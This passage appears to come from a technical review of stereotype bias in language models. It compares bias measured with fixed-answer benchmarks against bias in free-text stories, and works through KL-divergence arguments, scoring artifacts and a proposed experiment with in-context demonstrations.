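Sampling reveals small shifts in probability only if more than one answer has a substantial chance of being chosen. In the first worked example, the stereotyped examples doubled the odds of "nurse", which raised its probability from 0.60 to 0.75. If the probability starts at 0.97, doubling the odds raises it only to about 0.985, and sampling produces almost the same output as always picking the most likely answer.

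There are theoretical reasons to expect the training of chat models to narrow their distributions in this way. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a model trained only to maximise a reward can do so by putting all its probability on the response with the highest reward. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the resulting optimum:

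$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the original model's probability for response *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up with a probability of 52% when β is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50.

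Experiments suggest that training narrows a model's output, but their results differ on when this happens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that tuning sharply reduces the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, and that the effect of each training stage depends on the recipe and the model's size. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 responses from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

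Fortier and colleagues think this stage mostly brings out preferences from pretraining. They fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including a single new metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of later outputs. But after an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model didn't adopt that image, and 48% of its metaphors for time were about rivers. If stereotypes behave like metaphors, fine-tuning would strengthen a model's existing stereotypes more easily than it would add new ones.

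Narrowing isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for their target data, and that further fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. Che and colleagues also tested an ordinary instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its share of female characters was 78.6% with sampling and only slightly higher, 81.7%, with greedy decoding. The difference could be small because the model was already nearly certain of the gender in most stories, or because the average over 60 occupations hides changes in opposite directions.

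A narrow distribution can also make a model less responsive to its prompt. Dierking and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to train three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. As training went on, the models increasingly chose that side even when the prompt told them to take the other.

Some partly trained models could still argue for the requested option in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions. This fits the hypothesis that a prompt shifts written answers more than it shifts labels, though the prompts here contained instructions, not demonstrations. The scoring may also account for some of the difference. A multiple-choice question counted as a success only if the requested option had the higher probability for both sides of the disagreement, while a judge model rated the written answers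 on a seven-point scale. The scale can register a partial shift that a choice between two options would miss.

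## How small shifts add up over a long answer

A long answer involves many choices, and in-context examples may shift each of them a little. Take a story with ten independent details, such as who gives the orders and who bursts into tears. Without stereotyped examples, each detail has a 0.50 chance of fitting a stereotype, and with them the chance is 0.55. Anyone who checks a single detail will find a change of 5 percentage points. But the chance that at least six of the ten details fit the stereotype rises from 37.7% to 50.4%, a change of 12.7 points. These figures come from the binomial formula, with *p* as the chance for each detail and *X* as the number that fit:

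$$P(X \ge 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

The same arithmetic also magnifies corrections. An instruction that lowers the chance of each detail being stereotyped from 0.55 back to 0.50 reduces that chance by 5 percentage points and the chance of a mostly stereotyped story by 12.7 points. Relative to the original shift, though, the correction is no stronger for the story, because it reverses the whole shift in both cases.

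The size of the change depends on where the researcher draws the line:

| Chance for each detail | At least 1 of 10 fits | At least 6 fit | At least 9 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 99.75% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 99.90% | 37.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.55 | 99.97% | 50.4% | 2.3% |

Almost every story contains at least one stereotyped detail, so a test for at least one shows almost no effect. Stories with at least nine become more than twice as common, but their share of all stories rises by just over 1 percentage point. The average share of stereotyped details rises by exactly 5 percentage points regardless of story length, so a study that reports this average would find no magnification.

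### The chain rule and the data-processing inequality

Two standard results from information theory make the argument general. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here *P* could be the distribution of stories a model writes after stereotyped examples, and *Q* the distribution after neutral ones. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

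Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, set out both results in a study of what models can generate one token at a time. The chain rule splits the divergence between two texts into a sum over their tokens:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\; D\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

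The total difference between answers under the two prompts is a sum with one term for each token position. To compute a term, we take the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same text so far. We then average it over the beginnings that the model writes after stereotyped examples. No term can be negative, so further tokens can only add to the total or leave it unchanged. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives this sum for answers of varying length, where the number of terms also varies.

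Each detail in the ten-detail story contributes 0.0072 bits of divergence, for a total of 0.072 bits, but the total variation distance grows only from 0.05 for one detail to 0.127 for all ten. Pinsker's inequality caps this distance at √(*D* ln 2 / 2), which is 0.158 for the story. Small shifts therefore add up roughly with the square root of the number of details. With 100 independent details, the cut-off that best separates the two conditions is 53, and the chance of reaching it rises from about 31% in one condition to 69% in the other.

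The data-processing inequality concerns what happens when somebody reduces a text to a label. If *f* is any rule that turns a text into a label, then

$$D\big(f(P) \,\|\, f(Q)\big) \le D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The distribution of a label computed from a text differs between two conditions by no more than the distribution of the text does. This also holds for total variation distance. The rule that assigns the label may involve chance, as when a second model judges the text, as long as it works the same way in both conditions.

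This is because one label can cover both texts that become more likely after stereotyped examples and texts that become less likely, and these changes can cancel out. For instance, the chance that an odd number of details fit the stereotype is 50% both before and after the shift, to nine decimal places. The chance that at least six fit changes by 0.127, the full distance between the two distributions of stories. No other yes-or-no label based on the ten details could show a bigger change.

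### When one detail decides the next

The details of a real story aren't independent. Once the model has made a character a nurse or a mechanic, every later token depends on that choice, so the character's uniform, colleagues and pay tend to match it.

In the extreme case, the job determines every other detail. If the examples raise the chance of the stereotyped job from 0.50 to 0.55, then all ten details fit the stereotype 55% of the time and none fit it 45% of the time. The chance that at least six fit rises by only 5 percentage points, the same as for a single detail. The chain rule gives the same result. Once the job is written, both prompts lead to the same continuation, so every later term in the sum is zero.

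The effect on later details can be even smaller if they depend less on the job. Suppose the examples directly influence only the job, and each other detail has a 70% chance of fitting the stereotype if the job does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A 5-point shift in the job's chance of fitting the stereotype then shifts each other detail's chance by 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 2 points.

Dependence between details strengthens the effect when the examples also influence each later choice directly. Suppose a detail has a 70% chance of fitting the stereotype if the previous detail did and a 30% chance if it didn't, and the first detail has a 50% chance. On average, half of the details fit. If stereotyped examples add 5 points to all three chances, the average share over ten details rises to 57.8%, compared with 55% for independent details. The examples raise each later detail's chance of fitting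 both directly and by making the previous detail more likely to fit. The chain rule accounts for this because, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out, the beginnings of the text come from the first of the two distributions. Here, the model writes those beginnings after seeing stereotyped examples, so they are more stereotyped themselves.

Which case applies has to be tested, and it probably varies within a single story. A nurse's uniform follows from the job, but the examples could still influence separate choices, such as whether the nurse is brave or timid.

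### Models following their own earlier text

No published experiment appears to have given a model biased demonstrations and then tracked the bias from sentence to sentence within its answer. The closest evidence is Che and colleagues' test with partly written stories, where early text that leaned male led to more male main characters. However, their prompts contained no demonstrations.

A chatbot's earlier replies stay in its context, so research on conversations offers a rougher test. In *FairMT-Bench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 10,195 scripted five-turn conversations with six chat models and had GPT-4 judge the replies. In all six models, the share of biased replies rose with the number of turns. But the scripts also became more pointed, so the models might have given more biased replies at the end even without their earlier replies in context.

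Fan and colleagues compared the models' replies to the last prompt of each conversation with and without the preceding history. Five of the six models, all but Gemma 7B, gave more biased replies with the history, usually by 5 to 10 percentage points. The increase was large in scripts where the user referred to a group only by pronouns or spread an insinuation over several turns. In scripts where the user kept insisting that a request was harmless, the history made little difference or slightly reduced the bias. The history contains both the user's leading remarks and the model's replies, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

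In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) used a design that could separate such influences. They mostly studied errors of judgement, such as underestimating how long a project will take, rather than social stereotypes. Eight models made decisions with no earlier user message, after a neutral message, and after a message that showed one of nine biases. For four of the models, the table gives the average size of the model's own bias on a scale from 0 to 1.

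| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Biased messages raised bias above its starting level in six of the eight models, but neutral messages raised it in seven, and in most models the biased message had a smaller effect than the neutral one. Without the neutral condition, the biased content would seem to have raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.051, but compared with a neutral message, it lowered the score by 0.035. A message that showed one bias also didn't raise that bias more than it raised the others.

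The models responded to single user messages by choosing answers from a list, so the results are only weak evidence about how a model continues its own story. They are evidence against the assumption that bias in the context always accumulates. They also suggest that some of the increase in Fan and colleagues' conversations could come from the mere presence of a conversation history.

Repeated generation doesn't always increase stereotyping either. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), generative models passed their output to one another, starting from images of people. Depictions of emotions shifted towards women, in line with a common stereotype, but depictions of sports also shifted towards women, contrary to a stereotype.

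### What the inequality leaves open

The data-processing inequality applies to labels that someone reads off a text. In most of the label experiments, the model answers a separate prompt that asks for a label directly. The probabilities under that prompt form a different distribution, which can shift further than the text does without violating the inequality. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia found a much larger effect on pronouns than on captions, which is compatible with the inequality.

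Small shifts also add up when a model assigns labels instead of writing free text. If a model labels ten applicants, and stereotyped examples raise the chance of a stereotyped label from 0.50 to 0.55 for each, the chance of at least six such labels rises from 37.7% to 50.4%, just as it does for the story. The effect depends on the number of choices, so an answer with many parts can show a larger total shift than an answer with one part. This is not a reason to expect a larger shift in each part.

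A larger divergence between two sets of texts doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The divergence counts every change in wording. If all the demonstrations begin with "Once upon a time" and the model copies that opening, the divergence could be close to its maximum without any change in how the stories portray women and men. One harmful label, such as one that denies someone a loan, can also matter more than ten clichés in a story.

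Longer texts also give researchers more places to look for bias. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, point out that each item in a fixed-answer benchmark tests one concept chosen in advance. They extracted several hundred associations for each demographic identity, including "Asian" with "struggles to communicate", from more than 29,000 two-character stories per model and type of prompt. They kept an association only if it was more common for one identity than for at least one other and passed a significance test at the 5% level. About one in twenty concepts with no real link to identity would pass such a test, so the length of the list partly reflects how many concepts they tested.

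### Omission, subordination and wording

Some biases appear only when a model selects whom to write about and how. For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues had five models from 2023 write 500,000 short stories about school, work and relationships. The prompts called the characters American but didn't give their race or gender. The researchers estimated race from the names the models chose, then divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the US population. In workplace stories with no difference in power between characters, the median ratio was 1.34 for White characters and 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African ones.

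Other stories paired a powerful character with a dependent one, such as a star student who helps a struggling student. These are the counts for two common names in the classroom stories:

| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |

Maria, a name the researchers associate mainly with Latina women, was about 37 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star student. A labeling task about whether a given Maria was a good student could miss this entirely. Counting characters without their roles would also mislead, since it would show Latina students appearing far more often once the prompt included a struggling student.

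Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same stories for characters from other countries. They found them in only 9,710, and such characters were more than fifty times as likely to be in the dependent role as in the powerful one. Their rarity is partly a result of the prompts, which asked for Americans. When Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano for main characters from each of 195 countries, only 172 of 292,500 stories included a foreign character. The unequal roles are harder to explain that way. (None of these prompts contained demonstrations, so the counts show what biased examples might change and not what they do change.)

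Bias can also lie in how specific the wording is. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London council, made a female and a male version of each, and had models summarise both. Google's Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were for men. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched for invented diagnoses and found very few, so the differences came mainly from details left out of the women's summaries. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences, so this is a fault of Gemma rather than of summaries in general.

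Reducing these summaries to a sentiment label could make a bias against women look like a bias in their favour. Two sentiment classifiers rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men. But councils allocate care according to need, so a woman could receive less care if her summary plays down her illnesses.

Psychologists have proposed that people use more abstract language for behaviour that fits a stereotype ("he is punctual") than for behaviour that doesn't ("he arrived at nine"), a tendency called the linguistic expectancy bias. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) looked for this bias in six models. They asked for short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, one who is not, and one with an unrelated trait, then scored the words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). Llama 3.2 3B averaged 3.07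 for stereotyped traits, 3.17 for their opposites and 3.10 for unrelated ones, roughly in line with the theory. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 2.99, 2.93 and 2.96, a slight difference in the opposite direction.

Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were abstract enough to convey stereotypes. The scores don't support that very well. If the wording is about equally abstract whether or not the trait fits, the stereotype probably isn't making it abstract.

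Abstract wording may carry gender associations. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, compared human concreteness ratings for about 100,000 English words and phrases with the gender associations of the same terms in 12 language models. The most masculine tenth of terms was more abstract, with an average concreteness of 2.83, against 3.42 for the most feminine tenth. The overall correlation was weak, at −0.17, but models also gave more masculine words when asked for free associations with abstract terms. A story whose wording becomes more abstract might therefore also become more masculine in tone, even if its characters stay the same, although this evidence comes from single words and short phrases.

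## Comparing bias in short fixed answers and in free text

The largest published gap between free text and fixed answers comes from an experiment with photographs. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 image-reading models. Each model received a picture of a face with the note "I've attached my photo", followed by an unrelated request to write a short story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer a multiple-choice exam question. An unbiased model should respond in the same way whoever is in the photo. The table gives the bias scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

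| | Stories | Explanations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models, gender and race | 27.23 | 4.67 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5, gender | 14.53 | 3.59 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, race | 16.80 | 4.61 | 0.36 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that bias increases as tasks become more open-ended. This is limited support for the idea that a larger output space makes bias worse, because the three tasks also differ in what they measure. The study also used photos rather than demonstrations. A photo gives the model information about who the user might be, but doesn't show a pattern of answers to continue.

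### One formula for three different things

For gender, all three scores come from the same formula:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{|a_{\text{women}} - a_{\text{men}}|}{a_{\text{women}} + a_{\text{men}}}$$

In the story task, *a* is the number of stories for users of that gender that give the character a particular attribute, such as the job of mechanic. In the explanation task, it is how often a judge model picked that gender's explanation as the more technical one. In the exam task, it is the model's accuracy.

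A score of about 10 can be trivial or serious. A job that appears in 11 stories for women and 9 for men scores 10. A model that answers 60% of exam questions correctly for men and 50% for women scores 9.1, but that difference would be alarming.

High accuracy also limits the exam score. A model that averages 95% accuracy can't score above 5.3, because the largest possible gap is between 100% for one gender and 90% for the other. This may partly explain why models with better general performance had much lower exam scores, with correlations of −0.81 for gender and −0.84 for race.

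Cancellation probably lowers the explanation scores. The paper describes a separate score for each term, but the published gender scores mostly differ by multiples of about 0.14, which suggests that Hirota and colleagues pooled about 1,400 of the judge's choices for each subject. If so, more technical explanations of "vector" for men could cancel out more technical explanations of "integral" for women. In the story task, each job or personality trait has its own score, which can't be negative, so the scores can't cancel out.

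### How chance inflates a distance

A distance between two groups is almost never exactly zero, even when the model ignores the group completely. Suppose a model writes 500 stories for women and 500 for men, and picks each character's job at random from 50 equally likely occupations. Each occupation should appear ten times per gender, but the real counts might be 8 and 13. The total variation distance adds up all these accidental differences. With *n* outputs per group and a probability *pᵢ* for each category, its expected value is roughly

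$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TVD}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

This is about 0.18 for the 50 occupations and about 0.025 for a yes-or-no answer with equal probabilities. The free-text task therefore looks about seven times as biased, even though neither task contains any bias.

The measure that Hirota and colleagues used has a related problem. It gives each job, trait or field of study a score and then takes a plain average, so a job that appears once counts as much as one that appears 200 times. A job that appears once always scores 100, because all its appearances belong to one gender. These are the expected scores for an unbiased model that writes 1,000 stories, half of them for each gender:

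| Stories in which the attribute appears | Expected gender score with no bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 37 |
| 30 | 14 |
| 100 | 8 |
| 500 | 3 |

GPT-5's gender score of 14.53 is about what an unbiased model would get if each attribute appeared in 30 of its 1,000 stories. A model that invents more varied characters will also score higher, because each attribute then appears less often.

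One remedy is a permutation baseline, in which the researcher shuffles the group labels on the stories and recalculates the score many times. The average shows how large the score would be if the user's gender made no difference. Hirota and colleagues report no such baseline and set no minimum number of appearances, so readers cannot tell how much of the 27.23 is bias.

Their detailed results do suggest that some of it is. The gender score averaged 46 for jobs, which could take any value, and 23 for family situation, where the extraction prompt allowed only "single", "married" and "single parent". Jobs would have the higher score if chance inflated it, but also if jobs carry stronger stereotypes. With three equally common family situations, chance would produce a score of only about 4, so an average of 23 probably reflects a real difference between users, unless one of the three was very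 rare. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.09.)

The models' bias scores on different tasks were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. If open-ended tasks simply magnified a model's general level of bias, the models with the most biased stories should also have had the most biased explanations and exam results. Chance differences in the scores would also weaken these correlations, but the result doesn't support the idea that a model has a single bias that grows as its answers become more open-ended.

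### The same questions in different formats

A fairer comparison keeps the question the same and changes only how the model answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) does this with 360 gender questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark used in the retrieval experiments. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters chose from a list, rated their agreement with a statement, or answered in their own words. A larger model then sorted the written answers into the original categories.

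Bias was strongest and most consistent when the models chose from a list and generally weaker in free text, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models when choosing from a list but the least biased in free text.

One question describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing, and asks who is bad at maths. Llama 3.1 8B picked "The girl" from a list of answers but wrote "Neither of them" in free text. Gemma 3 12B picked "Undetermined" from the list but wrote the correct answer, "The boy", in free text.

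The rating format hid bias differently. On questions with too little information to answer, the models often agreed strongly with both stereotyped statements and statements that reversed the stereotype. These ratings cancelled out, leaving an average near zero.

Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that the written answers may only appear less biased. Their "unknown" category includes refusals, vague replies and the occasional irrelevant answer, as well as correct replies that the question can't be answered. The sorting model could also have missed subtle stereotypes. The answers name a person in a sentence or two, so they provide little evidence about bias in long stories.

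*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares BBQ questions with stories that a model continues. In one item, a man and a woman both drop out of graduate school. The BBQ version then says which of them plans to marry and adopt children and which has a job offer from an uncle. The story version refers to them only as "one" and "the other" and asks the model to continue. GPT-4 then identifies which person is which in the continuation.

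Each model continued every story twice, with the order of the two people swapped. A pair of stories counts as neutral if neither makes clear which person is which, or if one follows the stereotype and the other reverses it. The ten models were neutral in 54% to 69% of pairs in English and 49% to 61% in Korean.

These figures make the models look more biased than they are. A model that assigned the roles by coin toss would follow the stereotype in both stories a quarter of the time and reverse it in both a quarter of the time, so only half of its pairs would be neutral. The difference between stereotyped and reversed outcomes is a better measure because it would be zero for such a model. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 in English and from 0.13 to 0.25 in Korean, so all ten models still leaned towards the stereotypes.

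Jin and colleagues scored models on how biased their stories were and how biased their answers to the corresponding questions were. They found no relationship between the two scores in English and a slightly negative one in Korean. Within a family of models, the more capable versions tended to give less biased answers but write more biased stories. With only ten models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

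Some of the bias in stories may also arise because the model has to make a choice that it can avoid when answering a question. When a question doesn't contain enough information, the model can correctly answer "unknown", but a story about "one" and "the other" soon becomes awkward unless the model decides who they are.

### Refusals and "unknown" answers

On BBQ questions without enough information, the bias score (stereotyped minus reversed answers, as a share of all answers) falls whenever the model chooses "unknown" more often, even if its preferences stay the same. Here are three invented models that each answer 100 such questions:

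| "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Reversed | Bias score | Stereotyped share when the model names someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 80% |
| 75 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 80% |
| 95 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 80% |

All three models favour the stereotype four times out of five when they name a person, but their scores differ by a factor of 20. Declining to guess is a real improvement, since it is the only correct answer to these questions. But we can't infer much from the third model's score of 3 about what it would do if asked to write a story about a nurse and a surgeon.

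Refusals have a similar effect. When Hirota and colleagues tried four earlier benchmarks that ask about the person in a picture, GPT-5 gave no usable answer to between 49% and 97% of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to between 81% and 100%. They counted replies such as "Unsure" as refusals. If a benchmark counts these replies as unbiased, a model that refuses often scores very well. If it discards them, the score depends on the remaining prompts, which may not be typical. None of the models refused the requests for stories, explanations or exam answers.

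The models that Merzlyakova and colleagues tested abstained more often when answering in their own words than when choosing from a list that included "unknown". So abstaining doesn't always make fixed answers look fairer than free text.

Removing the "unknown" option can make a model look far more biased. In *Beneath the Surface*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2025) rewrote stereotypes from several benchmarks as everyday scenes with two possible continuations. In one scene, a person called Margaret in one version and George in the other sits among textbooks, and the continuations imply that the person is either bad or good at maths. The score is the difference between versions in how often the model picks the same continuation. GPT-4o scored −0.0008 on BBQ's unanswerable questions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no bias. On scenes based on the same stereotypes, it scored 66.93 out of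 100.

Much of that contrast comes from the scoring. The BBQ score has a sign, so stereotyped and reversed answers cancel out, while the new score is an absolute difference. The average also leaves out every pair of scenes with a difference below 20 points. Because the models were given each question about ten times, a model that answered by coin toss would reach that threshold by chance in about half of all pairs, and would average 28.6 on those pairs. The three Llama models in the study scored between 28.2 and 28.8.

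GPT-4o's overall score of 69.5 is far higher than random choice would produce, so the names and descriptions clearly influenced its choices, though not always towards a stereotype. One of its strongest associations linked women with success in business and men with limited opportunities.

The scenes are fixed-answer questions, like the BBQ items. They show that a model can look almost perfectly fair on one fixed-answer test and heavily biased on another, so there is no single level of fixed-answer bias to compare with bias in free text.

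### Short tests and realistic use

Free text doesn't have a single level of bias either. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared "trick tests" with tasks that people might really give a chatbot. One trick test used the pronoun sentences from WinoBias, and another measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for people learning English. All of them measured links between gender and occupation.

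Of seven models, the one that looked least biased on a trick test was also the least biased on a realistic task no more often than chance would predict. Results on the realistic tasks didn't match one another either, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped user profiles. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results are a good reason not to predict bias in stories from a pronoun test.

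Even the direction of the bias can change. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), eleven models and about 500 people per survey judged short descriptions of imaginary people. In one survey, they rated how likely a landlord would be to invite a flat hunter to a viewing, on a five-point scale. The human participants rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans, other things being equal. The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B rated them 0.15 points higher.

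The models still showed stereotyped bias on BBQ. When they continued the openings of Wikipedia articles, they also produced more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans, and about Islam than about Christianity. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger the favourable responses that models learn in training, but they didn't test this directly.

BBQ also has fixed answers, but its results agreed with those from free text, so this is not simply a contrast between fair labels and biased text. Within the free text, the results also depended on the measure. The continuations about African Americans were more positive in sentiment than those about European Americans, but they were also more often toxic.

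The largest recent study of stories handles chance much better than the one with photographs. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three models then extracted the character's other attributes. The researchers looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

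$$\mathrm{Lift}(a, b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 10% of all characters work in the arts but 30% of non-binary characters do, the lift is 3 (30% divided by 10%). An association qualified if it had a lift of at least 2 and passed a significance test that allows for the large number of pairs tested. A panel of 247 people then judged which associations reinforce a harmful stereotype.

Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of them linked non-binary characters with the arts, and ten linked high incomes with being Jewish. Some were recent models that do extremely well on fixed-answer tests, and Le Jeune and colleagues cite a score of 99.7% on BBQ for Claude Opus. They also report that every model wrote associations that it rated as harmful when asked.

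This is strong evidence that good fixed answers don't guarantee unbiased stories. It doesn't show how much more biased the stories are, because a number of associations can't be compared directly with a percentage of correct answers. Requiring a lift of 2 also leaves out weaker associations, such as a job that is 1.8 times as common among female characters as among all characters.

Fixed answers can also respond strongly to context. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked models which of three options most people would consider typical: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is unrelated. The options stayed the same while the introduction changed. Setting the scene in 1990 rather than 2030 raised the share of stereotyped choices by up to 9.1 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V3.2, describing an observer as dissimilar rather than similar raised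 it by 13.3 points.

These introductions contained no worked examples, and asking what seems typical to most people measures knowledge of stereotypes as much as bias. Still, shifts this large suggest that context can have considerable influence even when the answer is only a label.

A small follow-up tested whether framing the task as a story is enough to increase stereotyping. The prompt told four models that they were writing a short story, but they still had to choose one of the three options. Stereotyped choices fell by 4.5 points for GPT-4o mini and 4.9 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly because these models chose the unrelated option more often. The other two models showed no such fall. So if stories are more biased than labels, the word "story" in the prompt is probably not the cause.

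### The experiment that is missing

None of these comparisons gave the models biased demonstrations. Other studies varied the demonstrations but had models choose from fixed answers. *FLEX* (2025) tested whether models stay fair under misleading prompts. In that test, Llama 2 13B was robust without demonstrations but failed far more often after biased ones. Sivakumar and colleagues varied the stereotypes in their examples, but both of their answer formats were choices between fixed options. No published study appears to have given a model the same demonstrations and changed only the form of the answer.

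Such an experiment would need demonstrations that suit both short fixed answers and free text. If every example ends in a one-word job title, a model that has to write a paragraph must depart from the pattern, and that alone may reduce the examples' influence. Each demonstration could instead include both a person's job and a short paragraph about their working day. The prompt would then introduce Sarah, who works on a hospital ward, and ask for either her job or a paragraph about her day.

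Researchers should measure the same outcome in the short labels and the free-text paragraphs, which is whether Sarah is a nurse or a doctor. Someone who doesn't know which demonstrations the model saw would read the paragraphs and record her job. The model should be free to leave the job open in both forms, and the researchers should report how often it does. They should also sample the labels and the paragraphs at the same temperature, since always taking the most likely label could hide or exaggerate a shift.

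With *T* for the share of paragraphs that make Sarah a nurse and *L* for the share of labels that do, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = (T_{\text{stereotyped}} - T_{\text{reversed}}) - (L_{\text{stereotyped}} - L_{\text{reversed}})$$

The subscripts refer to the demonstrations. Comparing stereotyped examples with reversed ones of the same length removes the effect of simply adding examples. If stereotyped examples raise the share from 50% to 80% in paragraphs and from 55% to 70% in labels, Δ is 15 percentage points in favour of the hypothesis.

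The researchers should also compare odds, in case the labels and the paragraphs start from different levels. The same change in odds moves a share near 90% much less than one near 60%, so Δ could be large even if the examples affect both equally strongly.

The experiment would need about 3,100 independent answers in each of the four conditions to detect a Δ of 5 points with 80% power, if the shares are near 50%. The answers should come from many different descriptions, because repeated answers about Sarah mostly show how the model responds to Sarah.

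A third form of answer would help explain any difference. The model could write just a job title in its own words, without a list of options. If these free titles shifted as much as the paragraphs, the larger output space would be a plausible cause. If they shifted only as much as the labels, the cause would more likely be the length of the paragraph or the other details the model writes before Sarah's job.

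## Correcting bias with examples and instructions

If a model follows its examples, balanced or counter-stereotyped examples should be able to undo the effect of stereotyped ones. The claim that corrections work more strongly on free text than on labels depends on this, and on examples influencing free text more in the first place.

The mixture formula for generated records makes the argument precise. Let *G₀* be the gap between two groups in the model's zero-shot output, and *Gₑ* the gap in the examples. If the two groups are equally common throughout, the gap in the new output is

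$$G = (1-w)\,G_0 + w\,G_e$$

Suppose the model's own gap is 0.20 and the examples have a weight of 0.75:

| Gap in the examples | Gap in the output | Change from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.60 |

How far examples shift the output depends on how far their gap is from the model's own gap of 0.20, not from zero. Examples with a gap of −0.60 mirror the stereotyped ones, but they move the output twice as far because their gap is twice as far from the model's own, and they leave the output heavily biased in the other direction. Balanced examples remove three quarters of the model's gap, but would remove only one quarter if their weight were 0.25.

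The formula assumes that the weight doesn't depend on what the examples contain. But a model might give less weight to examples that contradict its training, which would make corrections weaker than the formula predicts.

### Counter-stereotyped examples and labels

The closest test with labels is the pronoun experiment by Sivakumar and colleagues. Compared with no examples, 100 stereotyped examples raised Llama 3 8B's selection bias by 2.9 percentage points, and 100 anti-stereotyped examples lowered it by 7.2 points. The formula predicts a larger fall than rise, since the model already leaned towards the stereotypes. But adding examples of any kind may also lower the score. Three balanced examples lowered it to 25.7%, and relative to that score the two shifts are almost equal, at 4.9 points up and 5.2 points down.

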